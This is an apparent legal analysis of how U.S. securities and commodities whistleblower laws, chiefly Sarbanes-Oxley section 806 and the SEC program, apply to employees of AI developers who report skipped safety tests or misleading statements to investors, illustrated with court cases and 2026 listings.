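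Anthropic submitted its draft on June 1, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). For more than five months, the company was preparing what it would tell future shareholders. During that time, the employees best placed to notice a mistake had no protection under section 806 if they told a manager, though they could have gone to the SEC instead.

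Suppose the tester warned a manager at Anthropic in October 2026 and was fired in December. Anthropic was a reporting company by December, and section 806 forbids a reporting company to fire someone "because of" a protected report. The section's wording doesn't require the company to have been a reporting company when the tester made the report. The tester would therefore have a reasonable argument for protection. If Anthropic had fired the tester in October, before it became a reporting company, the tester would have had no claim under section 806.

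### Kim v. xAI and the date of a dismissal

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, lost his job before xAI became part of a listed company. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the complaint *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026) in a California court on June 9, 2026. In it, Kim says he repeatedly warned colleagues and executives that xAI was neglecting safety. He feared that its chatbot, Grok, could help someone make a bomb or a biological weapon, and he proposed stronger tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. In August 2025, he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination by the model.

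Kim alleges in his complaint that he planned to present his work to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15, 2025, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him that Monday to silence him. He alleges that xAI also wanted to stop his shares from vesting.

Section 806 would not have helped Kim. It did not apply to xAI, which was private when it dismissed him in September 2025. SpaceX was also private at that time. It bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares that June, shortly after Kim sued. The complaint names SpaceX as a defendant because it took on xAI's liabilities, but xAI had no liability under section 806 for SpaceX to take on. Kim would also have missed the deadline. An employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it, and Kim's 180 days ended in mid-March 2026.

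The SEC program covers private employers, but the complaint mentions no report to the SEC and says little about investors. Kim was mainly concerned about users of Grok and members of the public who might suffer from its misuse.

All five of Kim's claims therefore rest on California law, which protects internal reports at private companies. He still has to show that he had reasonable cause to think xAI was breaking a law. His complaint cites a federal ban on spreading weapons instructions, state consumer protection laws and a state policy on discrimination by AI systems. SB 53, which protects warnings about catastrophic risk, might have suited his case better, but it took effect more than three months after he was fired.

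If xAI had fired him in September 2026 instead, section 806 would have applied to his employer. He would still have needed to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a kind of fraud or rule-breaking that the section covers.

### Private companies that work for listed ones

OpenAI's employees may have another way to use section 806, because its ban on retaliation also applies to a "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of a reporting company, and OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft.

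The Supreme Court considered this wording in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a case about two people who had worked for private companies that ran Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own, so outside firms chose the investments, prepared the shareholder reports and made the SEC filings. One employee had objected to accounting methods that overstated the funds' costs, and the other had found inaccuracies in a draft registration statement. Both said their employers had retaliated against them. The employers argued that section 806 protected only employees of public companies.

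The employees won six to three on March 4, 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that a law against a contractor firing "an employee" most naturally refers to the contractor's own employee, since a contractor can rarely fire anyone else's. She also noted that Enron's outside accountants, Arthur Andersen, had taken part in its fraud, and that Congress wanted people at such firms to speak up. The employers' reading would have left a "huge hole" in the law, because a contractor could devise a fraud on a public company's investors and then fire any of its own staff who reported it.

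Read literally, this protects the employees of any private business that has a public company as a customer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that even a babysitter might sue under Sarbanes-Oxley if the parent who employed them worked for a public company. In response, four of the justices in the majority pointed to limits the government had proposed. As the National Law Review recounts, the contract might have to last for a significant period, and the report might have to concern the contractor's work for the public company. The four did not settle the limits, because they considered the case a "mainstream application" of the law. The other two justices in the majority, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, said the limits had no basis in the statute's text.

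The limits therefore never had the support of a majority of the Court, but lower courts have adopted them. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private firm said he was fired for reporting a plan to overbill a publicly traded client. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case because, as the National Law Review explains, the client was the victim of the alleged fraud, not its perpetrator. The judge called it a close question, since overbilling a company also costs its shareholders money, but worried about turning Sarbanes-Oxley into a general retaliation law for every firm with a publicly traded client.

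In *Anthony v. Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Co.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected a claim that looked much closer to the one in *Lawson*. Mary Anthony supervised compliance at a private firm that sold mutual funds. She reported that some colleagues were trading without proper registration, and that one had traded in a client's account without speaking to the client. The court held that she was not providing services to the funds, and that the wrongdoing she reported was not committed by the funds or on their behalf. In its view, the law covers a contractor's employee who is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and sees fraud by that company.

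The case most like an AI developer's is *Tellez v. OTG Interactive, LLC, et al* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. OTG Interactive was a private company that supplied software for iPads in airport restaurants. It ran a trial in which customers at a Delta Air Lines concourse had to pay for certain games. Omar Tellez, its president, objected that the game makers' licences did not allow this, and he lost his job a few weeks later. Delta had a contract with the business and its logo was on the iPads, but it did not request the trial or know about it. The court ruled that the contract alone was not enough for Tellez to be covered.

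Suppose the tester works at OpenAI, and the skipped test concerns a model that Microsoft sells to its own customers. If OpenAI hid the problem from Microsoft, the case would resemble *Gibney*, with the public company as the victim. If OpenAI released the model without Microsoft's involvement, *Tellez* would be a serious obstacle. The tester would have a much better chance if Microsoft told its shareholders that the model had passed, knowing this was false, and the tester's job included supplying the test results to Microsoft. *Lawson* might then apply, but few people at OpenAI are likely to be in that position.

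*Lawson* could offer more protection to people who work at private testing firms. A listed developer might hire such a firm to evaluate its models over several years and then misreport the results to shareholders. An evaluator who exposed this would be in a similar position to an honest accountant at Arthur Andersen. However, the firm would need to be the developer's contractor, so an evaluator who tests a model independently, without a contract, might not qualify.

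### Where each developer stood in December 2026

Two of the largest stock market listings in history changed the legal position of many AI employees within six months. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The table shows how the listings affected people who work in the United States.

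| Developer | Shares listed since | Does section 806 cover the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1986 | Yes |
| Amazon | 1997 | Yes |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | 2004 | Yes |
| Meta | 2012 | Yes |
| SpaceX, including xAI | June 2026 | Yes, for retaliation since the listing |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Yes, for retaliation since the listing |
| OpenAI | Not listed | No, except perhaps as a listed company's contractor |

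Smaller developers that have never registered securities are in the same position as OpenAI. A "yes" in the table means only that the employer meets the test. To be protected, the employee must also have made a report on a subject the section covers, to someone who qualifies under it.

### Why the SEC and CFTC programs reach private companies

OpenAI's employees have a stronger claim to the SEC program because section 21F has no equivalent of the section 12 test. Section 21F bans retaliation by any employer and bases awards only on the money that results from an SEC case, so the program can cover any company capable of violating securities law.

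A private company can commit securities fraud. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal ban on such fraud, covers deception in the purchase or sale of a security registered on an exchange or "any security not so registered". A company that sells shares privately may be exempt from publishing a registration statement, but it still cannot legally lie to buyers. The SEC has brought fraud cases against private AI start-ups on this basis.

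OpenAI has many opportunities to make statements that investors rely on. EconoTimes reported that in December 2026 the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI told those investors that every model had passed a test that it had skipped, the tester could report a possible securities violation, just as an employee of a listed company could. Employees' sales of shares to outside investors can raise similar problems. A Form D notice, which Kohn's firm mentions in its guide, can be useful evidence that a private company has sold securities, but the sale itself triggers the fraud rules.

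The SEC also applies the program to private companies. In 2023, it penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for exit agreements that made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

*Egan v. TradingScreen* (2011), an early case sometimes cited for the same point, offers only modest support. Patrick Egan worked for TradingScreen, a private company that supplied trading software. He was fired after reporting internally that the chief executive was diverting business to another company the chief executive owned, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. Egan had not gone to the SEC himself, but he hoped to rely on a provision of Section 21F that protects disclosures already protected by Sarbanes-Oxley. A federal judge in New York decided that he couldn't, because Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to a company that was not publicly traded.

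The judge gave Egan another chance to show that the lawyers who investigated his complaint had passed the information to the SEC. He could not, and the judge dismissed the case later that year. The judge did not treat TradingScreen's private status as a bar to the SEC program, but because Egan lost for another reason, the decision is weaker authority on private employers than the wording of section 21F. Tellez's Dodd-Frank claim failed for a similar reason, because he had not told the SEC anything either. The requirement to report to the SEC is therefore a much bigger obstacle for OpenAI's staff than their employer's private status.

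The CFTC program covers private employers for the same reasons. Many firms that trade futures and swaps are private, so a program limited to listed companies would have missed much of the market Congress wanted the CFTC to police.

### Contractors and former employees

Many people who test and train AI models do not work directly for the developer. A staffing agency may employ them, or they may run their own small consultancies. Their employment arrangement can matter as much to whistleblower coverage as whether the developer is publicly listed.

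Robert Moody Jr. owned an insurance agency that sold policies for American National Insurance Company. The insurer cancelled his agency's contract after he accused its officers and directors of breaking SEC rules. In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that section 806 protects employees only from retaliation by their own employer. Moody's employer was his agency, which had not retaliated against him. The opinion is not binding precedent, but another court could still find its reasoning persuasive.

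The owner of a small firm that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models could lose a major client in the same way. An agency worker is slightly better protected, because a worker fired by the agency for exposing fraud by a listed developer can rely on *Lawson* to sue the agency. But the developer can achieve much the same result by ending its contract with the agency, and *Moody* suggests that the worker would then have no claim against the developer.

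The retaliation bans in the SEC and CFTC programs concern the terms and conditions of employment, so freelancers may find it hard to use them. Freelancers can still apply for awards, and so can former employees.

Former employees have less certain protection against retaliation. A company can still retaliate after they leave, for example by giving a bad reference or by withholding shares, as OpenAI once threatened to do. The Labor Department's rules for section 806 count someone who used to work for a covered company as an employee. But section 806 itself doesn't define the word, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A person who left Anthropic before it went public might have a claim if the company punished them in some new way after the listing, but the listing would not revive a complaint about an earlier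 dismissal.

### Staff outside the United States

Employees at Google DeepMind's London headquarters work for a subsidiary of a listed company, so section 806 covers their employer. However, the protection probably does not extend to people working outside the United States.

The leading case on the SEC program is *Liu v. Siemens* (2014). Liu Meng-Lin was a compliance officer for the Chinese healthcare business of Siemens, a German company. He told his superiors that he suspected colleagues of paying kickbacks to sell medical equipment in China and North Korea, and said that Siemens punished and eventually dismissed him for it. The federal appeals court in New York rejected his claim. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the court found no such indication in Dodd-Frank's retaliation ban. Siemens had securities listed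 in New York, but the important events in the dispute all happened abroad.

A DeepMind employee could point out that Alphabet is an American company and that managers in California may have taken part in the dismissal. This would make the case stronger than Liu's, but perhaps not strong enough. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to apply section 806 to a lawyer who had worked in Hong Kong for Morgan Stanley, an American bank. The court looked mainly at where the employee worked, and having an American parent company did not change the result. Under this approach, an engineer based in California would probably stay protected during a short trip to London.

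The SEC pays awards to whistleblowers abroad, including one of more than $30 million announced in 2014. A DeepMind employee in London could receive an award for a tip to the SEC, but would probably have no claim under US law if the company fired them for it.

British law may protect AI company employees better than US securities law does. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers who reasonably believe that their information tends to show a danger to anyone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. They can report to their employer and do not have to identify a broken law. A DeepMind tester in London who told a manager that a skipped test had put people at risk could rely on the Act even if the company had never mentioned the test to an investor.

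## When an AI safety problem is also a securities violation

No securities law requires an AI developer to make its models safe. A dangerous model becomes a securities matter only when the company misleads investors about something material.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known example from outside AI. After a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the company identified a safety problem in the plane's flight-control software. A month after the crash, it issued a press release that called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. It did not admit or deny the charges. The SEC has no authority over aircraft design, and its case concerned only what Boeing had said while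 it knew about the problem.

### What makes a statement to investors fraudulent

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which it wrote under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. In connection with the purchase or sale of a security, nobody may carry out a scheme to defraud, make an untrue statement of a material fact, or leave out a material fact that investors need to avoid being misled by what the company did say. Investors who sue for their losses must prove six elements, which the Administrative Review Board's decision in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011) lists:

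- a material misstatement or omission
- scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the statement, or on a market price that reflected it
- economic loss
- loss causation, meaning that the deception caused the loss and not, say, a general fall in the market

The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance, loss or loss causation. When a company is selling securities, the SEC can also use the parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 that require only negligence, as it did against Boeing.

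The false statement can appear outside a financial report. Since the 1960s, courts have accepted that a press release can be connected with share trading if investors could be expected to act on it. A system card, a developer's description of a new model and its test results, could probably qualify too.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, the Court weighs its probability against its magnitude. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it began trading. If skipping a test leaves a 1 percent chance of a disaster that halves the company's value, the expected loss is $7.5 billion, and most investors would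 want to know. If the worst fault the test could have revealed would cost $50 million to repair, the loss is about 0.003 percent of the company's value and probably immaterial.

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI disaster this precisely. In practice, the two sides would argue about how much revenue the model brings in, how important the company had said the test was, and whether the share price fell after the truth became public.

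Courts also distinguish claims that can be checked from general optimism, which lawyers call puffery. Someone can check the claim "Every model passed our biological-weapons test before release," but "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is too vague to check, and courts assume that investors discount it. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over a chief executive who had broken the company's published ethics code. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations, not a claim that everyone obeyed it. A safety framework may contain both general ideals and commitments to particular tests, and the commitments are much more likely to support a fraud claim.

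In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can also be misleading if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would not expect. If a developer writes that it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors may fairly assume that someone has tested them.

### The six subjects Sarbanes-Oxley protects

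Section 806 covers reports on six subjects. Four of them are crimes in the U.S. Code's chapter *Mail Fraud and Other Fraud Offenses* (2024). The table gives a hypothetical example of each at an AI developer.

| Subject | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud | A scheme to get money or property by deception, using the post or a courier | Posting a false test certificate to a customer to win a contract |
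| Wire fraud | The same, using telephone, email or the internet | Emailing a hospital group invented test results so that it buys a model |
| Bank fraud | Deceiving a bank or similar lender to get its money | Hiding a serious safety failure from a bank that is lending for a data centre |
| Securities and commodities fraud | Deception connected with a reporting company's securities, or with commodities | Telling shareholders that a model passed a test that nobody ran |
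| Any SEC rule or regulation | Rule 10b-5, and also rules on what companies must disclose and how | Leaving a known, material danger out of the annual report |
| Any federal law on fraud against shareholders | Other statutes that protect shareholders from deception | Misstating a model's safety to win a shareholder vote on a merger |

The victims of mail, wire and bank fraud do not have to be investors. In *Parexel*, the Administrative Review Board held that an employee can be protected without reporting any deception of shareholders. The tester could therefore have a case if the company lied only to its business customers. However, mail and wire fraud require a scheme to take money or property. A developer that hides a danger from people who might be harmed by its model, but who never buy anything from it, is not committing wire fraud against them.

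A company can break an SEC rule without committing fraud. Reporting companies must have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their public reports. In 2023, the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle an SEC case that was partly about its lack of such procedures for complaints of workplace misconduct. A tester could make a similar argument about a developer whose safety staff have no way to reach the people who write its risk disclosures. The SEC seems less interested in such cases now. Margaret Ryan, then its enforcement director, said in February 2026 that violations of this kind were not necessarily on a par with fraud, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But an employee's protection under section 806 doesn't depend on whether the SEC brings a case.

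The SEC program covers only securities violations, so a tester who told the SEC that the company had deceived a hospital, but said nothing about investors, would have a weak claim to the program's protection.

### Reasonable belief and the Parexel case

Section 806 requires a reasonable belief, meaning that the employee actually held it (the subjective part) and that a reasonable person with the same training, experience and information could have held it (the objective part). Courts may expect more from a lawyer than from an engineer.

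The subjective requirement, that the employee actually believed the company was committing fraud, could defeat claims by people who work on AI safety. A tester who complains because the model might kill someone, and who first hears about securities law from a lawyer after being fired, may never have held that belief. The complaint need not cite a statute or use the word "fraud", but an email that mentions what the company told its shareholders about the test would be useful evidence of what the tester believed at the time.

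The closest precedent for a falsified model test is *Parexel*. Parexel was a listed company that tested drugs for manufacturers, and Theresa Neuschafer was a research nurse at its unit in a Baltimore hospital. In March 2006, she noticed that the charts of four people in a study for AstraZeneca lacked the times of their cognitive tests. When she pointed this out, a colleague filled in the current time, although the tests had taken place earlier. The study's coordinator told her it was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a department manager, reported the same falsification and, later, false times for blood samples. Parexel dismissed both women that summer. It told Sylvester that she was not a team player and Neuschafer that her personality did not fit in.

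A Labor Department judge dismissed their complaints, partly because neither woman had mentioned fraud, shareholders or the SEC to her managers. In May 2011, the Administrative Review Board reversed that decision. It abandoned its requirement, borrowed from nuclear safety cases, that a report relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws. It also held that employees need not prove the elements of fraud, such as materiality or intent, or even show that the facts come close to them. Employees can also report a violation before it happens if they reasonably believe it is likely. On that reasoning, a tester could be protected for warning a manager about a false safety claim in a draft of the annual report.

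The women could also explain why false data mattered to investors. Parexel had told shareholders that it strictly followed the official standard for clinical research. The AstraZeneca study was a major source of revenue, and clients could cancel their contracts at 30 to 60 days' notice. An AI developer is in a similar position if it tells shareholders that it follows its safety framework and sells its models to businesses that can switch to a rival.

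But the comparison has limits. The Board assumed the women's allegations were true and sent the case back, so it never decided whether Parexel had committed fraud. And federal law sets detailed standards for clinical trials but no comparable ones for testing AI models.

Federal appeals courts no longer have to defer to the Board, and they disagree about how much of *Parexel* to accept. The Third, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have adopted its approach, but employees can still lose there. Justia's summary of *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016) describes an employee who said Oracle had fired him for reporting false sales projections. The Eighth Circuit applied the *Parexel* standard and ruled for Oracle because gaps of around $10 million meant little to a company with billions in revenue. The largest AI developers could make the same argument about most of their products.

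The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a middle position in a case with facts much like the tester's. Christian Nielsen managed fire engineering for AECOM, a publicly traded engineering company, and complained that a subordinate was letting fire-safety designs be marked as approved without review. AECOM fired him in June 2011. Judge Livingston, writing for the court in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014), agreed with the Board that a report need not "definitively and specifically" match a listed law, but doubted that an employee could ignore the elements of fraud altogether. Nielsen lost because he had not connected the missing reviews to shareholders. He had not said that any law required the reviews, that skipping them posed a specific hazard, or that they concerned an important project.

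A tester who reports only that somebody skipped a test risks the same result. The case is more like *Parexel* if the test concerned one of the company's main products, the company had told investors about its testing, and managers knew about the problem and did nothing.

The Ninth Circuit is the most important court for AI employees because so many of them work in California, and it takes one of the stricter approaches. In *Rocheleau v. Microsemi* (2017), a nonbinding decision, it held that an employee's theory must "at least approximate the basic elements" of the suspected fraud. The First, Fourth and Fifth Circuits have taken a similar approach. This standard is hard for engineers to meet, because they may know that a test did not happen but have no way to learn who wrote the statement to investors, or whether that person knew it was false.

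### Haugen, Zatko and Baig

Three former employees of social media companies have used securities law to raise problems that mainly affected the public, with very different results.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook who worked on election misinformation, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The complaints presented harm to users as a possible deception of shareholders by comparing what Facebook had told the public and its investors with what its own researchers had found. In one, Haugen cited an internal estimate that Facebook acted on only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech on the platform.

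No public SEC case against Facebook is known to have followed, but investors sued. BLB&G, a law firm representing them, says their suit relied on documents that a former employee leaked. In September 2024, the judge in *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta* (2024) dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2025), the surviving claims concerned statements that the company applied its rules consistently and statements about Instagram's effect on young people. The judge had to assume at that stage that the investors' allegations were true, so the ruling shows only that such statements can support a fraud suit.

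Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July, he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and user data, that many of its servers ran outdated software, and that executives had misled the board, regulators and investors about these weaknesses. Twitter said his account was inaccurate. He testified to the Senate in September, but the SEC is not known to have brought a case over his security allegations.

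Neither case tested the retaliation bans in court. Haugen had resigned, and Zatko had reached a settlement with Twitter before he went to the regulators.

In September 2025, Attaullah Baig sued Meta in a federal court in California, filing a *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025). He had become head of security at Meta's WhatsApp in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* reports his allegations that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. He thought Meta was breaking both securities law and an FTC order on privacy. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in January 2024, later told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC, and lost his job in February 2025. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

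Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation lawsuit against Meta on March 23, 2026. As Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains, she found that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, and that he had not given facts about the elements of securities or wire fraud. The summary in Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls, the checks that keep a company's financial records accurate.

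The judge allowed Baig to try again. Meta has since asked her to dismiss the fourth version of the complaint permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that Baig is repeating theories the court has already rejected, and that the managers who allegedly retaliated did not know about his protected reports. After making a protected report, an employee still has to prove that the employer knew about it and that it contributed to the punishment.

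AI employees could face the same difficulties as Baig. He held a senior position, described a serious problem that affected millions of people, and reported it to the SEC, but the judge still did not see enough of a link between his reports and any of the six subjects. The tester would do better to identify a particular statement to investors, explain why it was false, and say who knew that.

### The SEC's cases over false claims about AI

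The SEC has brought several cases against companies and founders who exaggerated their use of AI, a practice often called AI washing. In March 2024, it penalised two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely saying that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC brought both cases under the Investment Advisers Act over claims made to clients, so it did not have to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5.

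The SEC then brought two cases about private start-ups. In June 2024, it charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company that said it used AI to find job candidates, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. It alleged that she had lied about the company's customers and revenue as well as its technology. In April 2025, it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, over more than $42 million he had raised from investors. He had said that AI completed users' purchases automatically. Prosecutors, who brought a criminal case at the same time, alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand.

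The Presto Automation case is the most useful for employees of reporting companies. Presto, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on the Nasdaq, claimed in SEC filings and elsewhere that its voice system had removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still needed human help. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had made misleading statements and lacked proper procedures for checking its disclosures. It imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. An employee who had reported to a manager that people still helped with most orders would have been describing a breach of SEC rules, even if nobody had intended to deceive.

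The SEC continued to bring these cases under its new leadership. In May 2026, it sued a Texas man who had raised about $12.3 million from about 150 investors. According to Gibson Dunn, he had promised to trade cryptocurrencies with AI-based bots, and the SEC alleged that he spent at least $6.2 million of the money on himself.

All of these defendants allegedly lied about what their technology could do or how they used it. None of the cases concerned a safety test. Legally, a false claim that a model passed a test differs little from a false claim that it can do something. The Boeing settlement suggests the SEC would be willing to bring a case over a false claim about a safety test, but it has not yet brought one involving an AI model.

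### One skipped test, four versions

Suppose a tester at a publicly traded AI developer learns that colleagues skipped a test of whether an important new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tester complains to a manager and is fired. Whether section 806 protects the complaint depends mostly on what the company has told investors.

If the company's safety framework requires the test and the company tells investors that it ran the test, the tester's report is very likely protected. The statement is false and easy to check, and the manager who approved the release knew that nobody had run the test, which is evidence of intent even under the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach. The company's best defence would be that the test was too minor to matter to investors. To be protected, the tester must also have known or suspected, when complaining, that the company was misleading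 investors.

The outcome is much less certain if the framework requires the test and the company says nothing about skipping it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even when another SEC rule required the company to speak, but a half-truth still can. The framework is a public statement, but a promise to run future tests is fraudulent only if the company did not mean to keep it. But if the annual report says that the company "evaluates its models under its safety framework", the sentence becomes a half-truth because readers will assume that the evaluations took place.

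The tester could also argue that the silence broke one of the SEC's disclosure rules. *Macquarie* limits what investors can sue over, but the SEC can still enforce those rules, and section 806 covers reports that a company has broken any of them. A report about such silence therefore has a reasonable chance of protection if the model is central to the business and the company's filings mention the framework, and a poor chance otherwise.

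If the company fully discloses that it released the model without the required test, it has deceived nobody, so Section 806 almost certainly does not protect the tester's complaint, however dangerous the model is. The tester might have a case if the disclosure was incomplete, for example if the company said it ran out of time when it had really stopped the test because the early results were bad. The tester might also have a case if the company told investors the truth but told its business customers that the model had passed.

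In the remaining case, the company never promised the test to anyone. The tester is then complaining that the company should have been more careful, and that complaint is very probably unprotected. A general claim to "test our models rigorously" would help the tester only if the company had tested so little that the claim was misleading. SEC rules also require reporting companies to describe the main risks of investing in them, and a serious known danger might belong in that description. But the tester would need evidence of the danger, which the missing test might have provided.

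For a private developer, the same reasoning applies to a report made to the SEC. A tester whose employer has deceived nobody would have to rely on state law, including California's SB 53. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, even without a statute. LawAI warns that employees can rarely predict how a court will apply that rule, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether to speak up.

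### What a public offering changes

A private developer may describe its safety work in a blog post, a system card and a confidential presentation to investors. When it goes public, it has to describe its business and main risks in a registration statement, where a mistake has more serious legal consequences. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue over a material false statement in that document without proving intent to deceive. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have good reason to ask for evidence that each safety claim is true.

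Congress has given reporting companies some protection for forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. After listing, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's annual and quarterly reports. Each report could also contain a false statement about safety that an employee might notice.

Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2026 contains an example of such a statement. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI is accelerating AI progress. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is an example of disclosure, not wrongdoing. But Anthropic made a specific claim and gave its basis, so employees who know the internal evidence can compare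 the two. If employees of any company found that such a statement contradicted the evidence, they could connect their concern to an SEC filing.

Companies' lawyers also put many warnings in these filings about what might go wrong, which makes it harder to show that the company misled anyone. A warning does not protect the company if the event has already happened. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case over filings that said other companies might misuse its users' data, when it knew that one already had. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Alphabet on a similar theory, over a software flaw in its Google+ social network. An AI developer runs the same risk if it warns that its staff "may fail to complete" safety tests when it knows that they have already failed to do so.

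### Honesty to investors and safety for the public

Even at public companies, AI employees have to present a public danger as a harm to investors, as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in 2024. The four versions of the skipped test support the objection, because the model is equally dangerous in each. If the company fully discloses the skipped test to shareholders, the model is no safer, but the tester probably loses their protection.

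Materiality is also a problem because it measures importance to investors. A company's most dangerous model might be one that it uses only internally and that brings in no revenue. A huge danger to the public might be only a modest risk to the share price if most of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers who could not sue. The SEC also cannot order a developer to run a test. Gibson Dunn quotes its chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that the agency "must operate within its mandate as a disclosure agency".

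Defenders can reply that disclosure changes behaviour. A company that would have to tell shareholders it had released a model without a biological-weapons test might decide to run the test. Customers, insurers, journalists and safety regulators also read SEC filings, and some of them can act on a danger when the SEC cannot. Most of the evidence that a company lied about a test is also evidence a safety agency would want.

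This reply is convincing for companies that have made specific promises about important products. It is weaker for other companies, because securities law gives companies some reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a named test makes a statement that its employees can later show to be false, while one that promises only to "take safety seriously" risks very little. Companies also have reasons to promise more. Large business customers often want specific assurances before they buy, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. If those pressures weakened, companies could reduce their employees' protection by writing vaguer safety policies.

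## When an AI company's conduct falls under commodities law

A tip to the CFTC depends on whether somebody committed fraud or manipulation involving a commodity or a contract based on one, not on what a company has told its shareholders. Until recently, few AI company employees would have come across such conduct. Now people bet on events at AI companies, and exchanges plan to offer contracts on the price of computing power.

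### What the CFTC polices

The CFTC supervises futures and swaps trading by setting rules for exchanges and brokers and watching for abuses. It doesn't regulate ordinary sales of a commodity, such as a shipload of wheat or a bar of silver, but it can sue people who commit fraud or manipulation in them.

That power comes mainly from section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which bans "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract on a regulated exchange, or a sale of any commodity in interstate commerce. The CFTC implemented the ban in 2011 with Rule 180.1, which it modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 (law firm Gesmer, *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*). Rule 180.1 covers the kinds of deception that Rule 10b-5 bans, as well as false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price, if the sender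 knows the report is false or is reckless about it. A companion rule forbids manipulating the price itself.

These rules apply to "any person", so a private company like OpenAI is in the same position as Alphabet.

The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of "commodity" starts with a list of farm products that includes wheat, cotton, eggs and frozen orange juice. It then adds "all other goods and articles", and all services, rights and interests in which people deal in futures "presently or in the future". Congress excluded onions, after two traders cornered the onion market in the 1950s, and cinema box office receipts, but almost anything else can qualify. In 2018, a federal judge in Massachusetts let the CFTC proceed with a suit over a little-known cryptocurrency called My Big Coin, on which nobody traded futures. The judge thought it was enough that people traded futures on bitcoin, because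 both were virtual currencies.

### Betting on inside knowledge

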